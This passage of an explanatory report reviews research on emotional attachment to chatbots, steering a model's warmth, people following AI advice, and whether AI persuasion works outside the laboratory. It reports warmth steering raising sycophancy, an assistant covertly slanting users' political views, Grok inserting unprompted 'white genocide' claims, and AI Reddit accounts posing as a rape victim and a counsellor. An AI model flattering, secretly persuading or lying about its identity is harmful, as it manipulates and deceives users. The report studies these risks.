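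Boles reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after major updates to Replika and ChatGPT. Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic roleplay in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor, in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health.

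The bigger shift among Replika users is consistent with people getting more attached to companions than to assistants. But Replika made its change abruptly, while OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, so surprise may explain part of the difference. De Freitas also acknowledges that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average and may have fewer friends offline.

### Turning a model's warmth up and down

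To test whether a model's behaviour causes attachment, researchers have to vary only that behaviour. Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and AISI did this with a steering vector.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

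steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At zero, the model behaves as usual. At positive values, it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences of its own, and shows an interest in the user's life. At negative values, it is cold and formal.

To find the right list of numbers, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector v step by step to raise the following score, averaged over the examples:

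log σ( dβ × [ log P(warm with dv) / P(warm) − log P(cold with dv) / P(cold) ] )

P is the probability that the model gives a reply, with or without the vector. The direction d is randomly +1 or −1, β is a constant (0.1), and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. So that one vector works in both directions, the score rises if adding it (d = +1) makes the warm reply more likely and the cold reply less likely, or if subtracting it (d = −1) makes the warm reply less likely and the cold reply more likely.

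The researchers trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and chose one for layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter version. They then had 297 people talk to the model at different values of λ. Participants rated it as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies remained coherent.

Users can get a model to abandon written instructions during a conversation, although such instructions would have been simpler than steering. In simulated conversations, a user asked the model halfway through to behave more like a tool or more like a close friend. Models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The researchers ran this test at stronger settings than they used in the trial.

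Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tested (λ = −1.5) to 89% at the warmest (λ = 1.5). The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but the warmer models probably still agreed with participants more. Some of the effects that the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore be effects of agreement or flattery.

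### A month of conversations

The main trial began with the 2,028 people who had answered the survey, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomly assigned half to discuss their health, careers and relationships and half to debate British policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started finished the trial, and dropouts were no more common in one group than another.

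Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The two studies had 3,534 participants in total. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between a single conversation and a month of conversations are weaker evidence than comparisons within each study.

After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Each Friday they rated their attachment to it, including how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month.

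The table shows two of the randomised comparisons, in points on the 0 to 100 scales. One compares warm models (λ above zero) with cold ones (λ below zero), and the other compares emotional conversations with political ones.

| Outcome | Warm against cold model | Emotional against political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
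| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Model more a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The topic of conversation affected people's reliance more than the model's manner did. This is partly because researchers measured reliance by asking participants whether they had acted on the model's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, and a debate about rail policy gives them little to act on. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. Even when the model had no memory, people with a warm one thought it remembered more about them.

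### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of a similar pattern in people's use of AI.

Participants came to like the warm models less over time. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold models, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold models rose by slightly more, so at least half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a formal assistant.

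Participants' sadness that the week's conversations were over rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the whole month, it was 6.0 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. The increase came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. The question had a different meaning that week, so the rise may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a growing need for the model.

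People who used warm models became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (5.8 points, confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), which is the stronger evidence of wanting. The researchers found no such effect a month after a single conversation.

They also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call dependency formation. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The figure is one in 11 when a warm model that discusses emotional subjects is compared with a cold model that discusses politics. The classification depends only on the direction of each change, so the pattern is a possible warning sign and far from a diagnosis. Someone whose enjoyment fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point is in the same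 group as someone who seriously struggles to stop.

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a λ of 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat to either side of 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising by about 1 point a year on a 10-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, between the trial model's ordinary behaviour and the most appealing setting.

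Companies often train their models using people's ratings of single conversations, and a warm manner has the largest advantage in a first conversation. A developer who relied on such ratings would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model a month later, and could make users more attached without intending to.

### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

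AISI's December 2026 review reports that 44% of people who had talked to a model daily chose to say goodbye, against 28% of those who had had one conversation. Both figures come from research by Kirk and colleagues, who give the 44% and report that the odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after a single session. Dividing odds of 44 to 56 by 2.02 gives the equivalent of 28%.

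The 28% is a useful baseline for how many people will say goodbye to a chatbot they have just met, whether from politeness or curiosity. The extra 16 percentage points could come from a month of contact, but people who complete a month of daily sessions may also be more conscientious or fonder of chatbots to begin with. Those who said goodbye reported much more sadness about the end of the conversations than those who didn't (66 points against 36), so saying goodbye seems to have meant something to many of them.

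It is less clear that a warm manner caused the goodbyes. They were most common with moderately warm models, but the coldest model also received many, and the difference between warm and cold models was not significant. About 16% of people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

### Wellbeing after a month

Warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold models did, by 2.5 points after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, people with warm models were no better or worse off than people with cold models. The difference in emotional health, a combined measure of mood, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule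 out all but very small average effects of warmth over a month of short conversations.

People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, while the policy group's was slightly better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial. This explanation is tentative, because the comparison with the single-session group wasn't randomised and it would be surprising if debating policy with a chatbot were good for people's emotional health.

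The randomised comparison is between two kinds of AI, so it shows that warmth doesn't help, but not whether talking to a chatbot is better or worse than not talking to one.

A month with a warm model also changed what people believed about AI in general. Compared with people who had cold models, they rated AI systems 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious and having feelings, although most still doubted that AI systems are conscious or have feelings. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the belief that AI systems actually are conscious and have feelings.

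### Acting on a chatbot's advice

People who confide in a chatbot often ask it what to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow the advice they get, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o.

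The researchers randomly varied three features of the chatbot: how strongly its instructions stressed safe practice, whether it offered concrete steps or general advice, and whether it had access to the participant's personal details and answers. A control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o also offers suggestions in chats about hobbies, and 59.5% of the control group, who had those chats, reported following them. The 75.6% alone therefore exaggerates the chatbot's influence over serious decisions. Discussing a personal problem added 16 percentage points, and part of that may be because the chatbot gave more advice in those conversations.

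All these figures are self-reports. Some participants may have claimed to follow advice because they thought the researchers expected it, and the AI may have told others to do what they already planned. The trial also had no group with a human adviser, so it doesn't show whether people defer to AI more than they would to a friend.

Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalisation had a similarly small effect in AISI's persuasion experiments.

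Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people don't adjust their trust to what is at stake. More than 60% followed the advice even when the problem was severe or the suggested action had large consequences. But people with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow it (62%), which suggests some caution. Following high-stakes advice can also be the right choice, as when a chatbot tells someone to have a lump examined. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites another experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its reasons were poor, so people don't seem to accept whatever they read.

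Only 0.09% of replies in this trial were potentially harmful. The researchers trained a model on professionals' judgements to detect harmful replies and replace them before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Ordinary users don't have the filter, and they may bring a chatbot much worse problems than the participants did.

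The advice left people no better off than the hobby chat did. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 standard deviations lower on wellbeing than the control group, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about it. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Between 6% and 8% of participants got markedly worse on measures of depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every group.

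People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who hadn't. This was also true of advice about hobbies, so the most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both take suggestions and feel better. Some advice also takes longer than three weeks to help. Someone who starts retraining as an electrician after a careers conversation may be tired and short of money at the follow-up, but glad of the advice two years later.

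### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people stop using AI assistants. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

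Very few of these people used AI for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the group that gave it up for one day. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their emotional state, broader wellbeing and working time did not change detectably.

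Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help from other people. Someone who would have asked a sister for a recipe or a colleague for ideas asks ChatGPT instead and misses the conversation. About 8% of the two-week group's written answers described turning to people for this kind of help, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew that they were giving up AI, and people who expect a break from technology to be good for them may report that it was. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the control group. In the control group, 26% left before the end, compared with 14% of the other participants. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the data to account for this difference in dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

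Two weeks after the experiment, the effect on loneliness persisted at 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered. The people who had given up AI for longer also reported using it less than the control group, but usage data from the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference. Some may have cut back on other AI systems, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about self-reports. Self-reports are also the only evidence that people in AISI's trial followed a chatbot's advice.

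Kirk and colleagues found no effect of a model's warmth on social health, which is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result. Kirk and colleagues gave people short conversations with warmer or colder models, while Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it daily. A chatbot's manner may not affect loneliness even if the time people spend with any chatbot does.

Some similar evidence comes from people who do use AI for company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. However, only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use the app themselves, so their isolation may have come first. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes mixed results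 from an earlier randomised trial that lasted several weeks. Heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to be lonelier and more reliant, while others seemed to get short-term relief.

### Whether to call it attachment or addiction

In the summary of her December 2025 talk, Gausen describes AISI's results as "addiction-like patterns", because people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Other researchers disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word.

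One problem is that researchers draw different conclusions from the same evidence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, covers one study that defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find hard to give up. Other researchers treat discomfort without AI as a sign of a deeper emotional bond. A user who feels anxious during an outage could therefore count as addicted in one study and attached in another.

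"Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," De Freitas told Boles, since it can bring a sense of security and support. According to D3, a research institute at Harvard, De Freitas separates secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that causes anxiety, for instance when a companion responds inconsistently. On this view, the harm may come as much from a company changing its product without warning as from the bond itself.

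Addiction usually implies that someone carries on despite harm to their health or livelihood. Kirk and colleagues use this standard for severe dependency, and the results of their trial did not meet it, since the warm models left people's wellbeing unchanged. They suggest that displacement, in which chatbots crowd out healthier activities, may describe the problem better. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, another 2026 review, compares Replika users' grief and anger at losing erotic roleplay to withdrawal, but adds that this may not amount to a diagnosable condition. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* points out that a high score on a questionnaire about chatbot dependence doesn't by itself indicate addiction or harm, because intensive use can be productive or merely habitual.

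*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling, because clinicians have begun to see vulnerable people whose mental health got worse after intensive use, with psychotic symptoms in rare cases. The article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot was the cause. But AISI's trials can't rule out rare harms of this kind. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably not include a single case.

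"Attachment" in its ordinary sense seems a fair word for what Kirk and colleagues measured, because people felt sad when the conversations ended and many stayed to say goodbye. The evidence for addiction is much weaker. The researchers paid participants to turn up every day, so their attendance doesn't show that they felt compelled to talk to the model. In the abstention experiment, 81% of those who finished the two weeks had stayed off AI completely, which suggests that most regular users can stop if someone pays them. However, Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone addicted would probably have refused.

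## Whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life

In AISI's trials, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot, chose the subject and usually measured opinions as soon as the conversation ended. These conditions are absent in ordinary life, so a chatbot that shifts opinions by 10 points in an experiment may have a much smaller effect on an election or a public debate.

### From one conversation to a vote

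For a persuasive chatbot to change the result of a vote, several things have to happen:

- People start a conversation in which the chatbot can make its case.
- They stay long enough to hear it.
- The argument moves them.
- They remain moved until polling day.
- They act on their new opinion.
- Rival messages don't cancel the effect.

AISI's persuasion experiments mainly measure how far the argument moves people. To see how much the other factors matter, suppose the town from the earlier example holds a referendum on closing its high street to cars. It has 100,000 voters, and the campaign for closure has a chatbot that moved opinion by 10 points in an experiment. The numbers in this table are invented.

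| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% of voters try the chatbot | 10,000 people |
| Stay | Half of them hear the whole argument | 5,000 people |
| Be moved | They move by 10 points on average | 10 points each |
| Remain moved | 40% of the effect lasts until polling day | 4 points each |
| Act | Each lasting point changes 0.5% of their votes | 100 votes |
| Rival messages | The other side wins half of these back | 50 votes |

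The 10-point effect ends up changing 50 votes out of 100,000. A chatbot twice as persuasive would change 100, which is still very few.

Now suppose that half the town uses one popular assistant, and its maker has it argue for closure. Of these 50,000 people, 80% hear the argument, and 60% of the effect lasts because the assistant keeps returning to the subject. Nobody campaigns against it because nobody has noticed. The same 10-point effect then changes 1,200 votes. The assumptions about reach and opposing campaigns therefore matter more here than any likely improvement in the model.

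The steps also affect one another, which simple multiplication does not account for. For example, a chatbot that argues harder may shift its listeners' views more but drive more of them away.

### How many people ask AI about politics

AISI has some data on how many people ask chatbots about politics in ordinary life. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of 4 July 2024. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics, equivalent to about 13% of all eligible voters.

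AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* states that the 13% sought information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". The survey question was broader. It covered the previous four weeks and asked about "UK current affairs or political issues", with the election as one example, so a person who had asked a chatbot about a rail strike would count. In the same survey, only 9% named chatbots when asked where they had found out about political issues, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 27% for newspapers. The 13% figure is best treated as an upper limit on how many people used AI for election research in 2024, though the share has probably grown since.

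Of the people who had used a chatbot for political information, 87% found it accurate, 62% thought it politically neutral, and 47% felt that it had influenced their perspective. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, but the last figure does suggest that some of these conversations had an effect.

The share of conversations about politics is much smaller than the share of users who discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% (roughly 25 conversations) included a request for a voting recommendation.

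These figures are compatible with AISI's. If someone has 40 conversations a month and each has a 0.5% chance of being about an election, the chance of at least one such conversation that month is about 18%. So a fair number of voters may consult a chatbot about an election, but most of them will do so only once or twice.

Users also mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations on political subjects and found that seeking information, writing and processing documents accounted for 89.5% of what users asked for. Someone who wants help with a benefits form, for example, hasn't asked to debate welfare. A chatbot could still slant its answers to factual questions, and users might be less alert to this than to an open argument.

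### What people learn from asking

AISI also tested whether people who ask chatbots about politics end up misinformed. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 people in Britain, who rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched two of the topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

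On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 points respectively. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the benefit of researching a topic at 0.26 units (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32) and the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

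Chatbots and search therefore had nearly the same effect on knowledge, but both effects were tiny. The trial is also less conclusive about their equality than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible. To show equivalence, the whole interval for the difference would have to lie within that range, but it extends well beyond it in both directions. Chatbots could be about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective.

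In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support their existing beliefs. Neither instruction made a detectable difference compared with ordinary GPT-4o (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12 for the two combined).

This result is surprising because GPT-4o moved opinions by more than 8 points in AISI's persuasion experiments. People who ask their own factual questions may give a chatbot fewer chances to argue. But the design may also have hidden an effect. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and the statistical model did not account for which side it was. If the chatbot made some people better informed and others worse informed, the two effects would largely cancel out in the average. The trial therefore does not show that such instructions are harmless.

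 The trial can't settle that question either way.

In its Trends Report, the AI Security Institute wrote that growing persuasive abilities "have not yet manifested in increased real-world belief in misinformation". The trials can't support such a broad claim, because they measured what paid participants believed after a short research task, not what the public believes. The institute did add that other studies had found AI increases belief in misinformation. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they left out models known for a strong political slant and that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries.

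### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, political scientists at Columbia and Yale. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

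- The control group used an ordinary assistant.
- The stealth group's assistant argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The single-conversation group used an ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. To avoid suspicion, they designed the stealth assistant to mention basic income in passing, at most once in a relevant session.

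The researchers had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to every group's home page, and by the end 60% of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned at least once. The assistant still raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

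Low exposure explains only part of this difference. Among people who received the assistant's argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. The messages were probably too slight to have much effect, since a typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

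The comparison also favoured the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as quickly as those in AISI's 2025 study, to a little over a third after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.13. It would then be four times the effect of hidden persuasion rather than ten times.

A smaller test in the same project gives more reason for concern. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly took either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently work when users have a reason to discuss the subject. The stealth assistant's main obstacle was having to introduce a subject its users hadn't asked about.

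Steering users' views more aggressively would be risky for a company. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed. Even with the restrained assistant in the experiment, the stealth group saw slightly more bias than the control group did and was slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. These differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and both groups used the assistant about equally. But participants were paid to use it, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary customers would leave.

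Velez and colleagues list limitations that suggest the effect in ordinary life could be smaller or larger than in their study. A more divisive issue would probably have produced an even smaller effect, and ordinary users have no payments or suggested topics to encourage them. But a determined company could train its model to persuade, as AISI did, instead of relying on written instructions. It could also feed the model biased sources, and its users would have years to come to trust it.

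### Why sceptics expect little effect

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots are persuasive in experiments, but argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once you have it. This is a strong objection to the idea that a political campaign could sway voters with its own chatbot, since few would choose to spend ten minutes with one. It applies less to a company whose assistant already has millions of users, although the stealth experiment suggests that such a company would struggle to turn their attention to politics.

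According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views*, AISI's collaborators on the 2025 persuasion study also acknowledged that long conversations full of information, which worked best in their experiments, may be the hardest to achieve in real life.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. This can be consistent with AISI's contest, in which AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and spreading new ideologies. A model could be the best in the world at typed arguments and still be mediocre at most of these.

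Linch also gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, which took place in contrived conditions. But such an impression depends on people noticing the persuasion. It may leave out successful propaganda accounts, which are harder to discover than the clumsy ones that get caught and make the news.

Tadepalli makes the argument from absence of evidence most directly. Every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use these models, so if the models were superhuman persuaders, someone should have seen evidence of it outside a study by now. Tadepalli finds no such evidence. Tadepalli is interested in the question partly because it tests whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to messier ones.

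This is a good argument against the claim that AI already decides elections, but a weaker one against the claim that AI has a modest effect. A one-point shift in a national vote would be very hard to detect, because a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points and campaigns try many things at once. Organisations may also need several years to learn how to use a new technology well.

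### Evidence from real elections

The strongest reason to expect larger effects is that chatbots have changed people's views of candidates during real campaigns. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They also ran an experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

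The conversations lasted only three to five rounds. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, even in the contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues report larger effects on candidate preference than researchers usually find for video advertisements. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

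These participants were hearing from real campaigns at the same time, which makes the experiments more realistic than a study of an obscure policy, but the researchers still supplied the conversation. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real political settings. That knowledge probably made them more resistant, but in ordinary life a voter who doesn't want to be persuaded could avoid the conversation altogether.

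Rival messages could also reduce the effect more than these experiments suggest, since if one party has a persuasive chatbot, the other can get one too. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* argues that many studies leave out the hostility and group loyalties of ordinary political debate, which may make people harder to persuade.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign cares about how many votes it can win for its money, so cost per persuaded voter is a more useful measure than the size of an effect. It can be written as:

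cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to receive the message ÷ share of recipients who are persuaded

In a hypothetical campaign, if it costs $3 to get someone into a conversation with a chatbot and 5% of those people change their minds, each persuaded voter costs $60. A chatbot that costs almost nothing to run can still be expensive to use if the campaign has to pay for advertising to bring people to it.

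*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. It combines two survey experiments with a simulation of real-world use, and accounts for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon reports its estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

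On those figures, AI would make persuasion between a quarter and a half cheaper. In a two-candidate race with a margin of 10,000 votes, a campaign would need about 5,000 people to switch sides, which would cost roughly $240,000 to $375,000 with AI and $500,000 without it. That saving is useful but would hardly transform politics. These estimates assume that every voter costs the same to persuade, which is unlikely, since the people who are easiest to reach and persuade come first.

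The estimates could fall if models become more persuasive or someone finds a cheaper way to reach people. A company that already runs a popular assistant would pay almost nothing for access to its users, but might lose much of their trust if they found out.

### Persuasion that people have already found

Some organisations already use AI to influence people. AISI's December 2026 review includes cases of infiltration, recruitment and propaganda, but AISI cautions that these cases don't show how effective the influence is. An operation that publishes thousands of posts may reach hardly anyone, and the people who run it have an interest in exaggerating its success.

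These operations do avoid one obstacle that a chatbot faces, because they put messages where people are already reading. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* argues that even if each message has only a modest effect, being able to produce many of them makes it harder to keep online information reliable. That is plausible, but more messages help only if people see them, and a reader's attention doesn't grow with the number of posts.

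The most striking evidence of AI persuading people outside the laboratory comes from an unauthorised experiment on Reddit. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts performed at the 98th percentile among real users. GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate its written arguments of the same kind.

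The accounts also lied about who they were. One pretended to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion won't follow research ethics either. AISI's trials can't easily reproduce such tactics, so they may underestimate what a dishonest operator could achieve.

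The Reddit result is also limited because members of that forum have asked strangers to change their minds, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention or overcome a reluctance to debate. The two percentiles also measure different things, since contractors judged the quality of arguments while forum members reported whether their views had changed. The experiment is good evidence that AI can persuade willing readers outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that AI could persuade people who weren't looking for a debate.

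### If people don't want to leave

The sceptics' case depends on how people use chatbots now, but the growing desire for AI companionship that Gausen described could change that. People who rely on a chatbot emotionally might stay in conversations they would otherwise leave, giving it more chances to influence them.

There is little direct evidence so far on whether attachment to an assistant makes people easier to persuade. AISI's trial measured attachment, but not whether attached users were easier to persuade about politics. Participants also used a new assistant for only four weeks, so the trial is weak evidence about people who have used a companion for years. In the stealth experiment, the views of people who had trusted the assistant beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations and those of the rest by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

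Raising politics would still be difficult in longer conversations. A companion that suddenly began to argue about tax policy might seem as odd as Grok did, and could damage the bond that made it influential.

The difficulty is much smaller for personal decisions. People already ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and most participants in AISI's advice trial said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. A user might well ask a chatbot how to spend their savings, which would give a company or fraudster an opportunity to influence the decision. The small effect of hidden political persuasion is therefore weak evidence about how much a trusted chatbot could influence such decisions.

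## Whether these harms count as frontier security risks

AISI has published three criteria for choosing which risks to study. The risk should be able to cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI should make it worse, and a government research body should be the right one to deliver the solution. AISI describes these as factors it weighs, so a risk doesn't have to meet all three.

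AISI states its harm criterion in two ways. When it explains its approach, it requires severe harm "or" a threat to national security, but when it introduces its risk domains, it requires severe harm "and" a threat to national security. This matters for emotional reliance, which could hurt many people without threatening national security. AISI is also inconsistent about where persuasion belongs. In its Trends Report, it lists three domains as "critical to security and innovation" (persuasion, hacking, and chemistry and biology), but it presents the persuasion results in a later chapter on societal impacts.

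### How severe the harm could be

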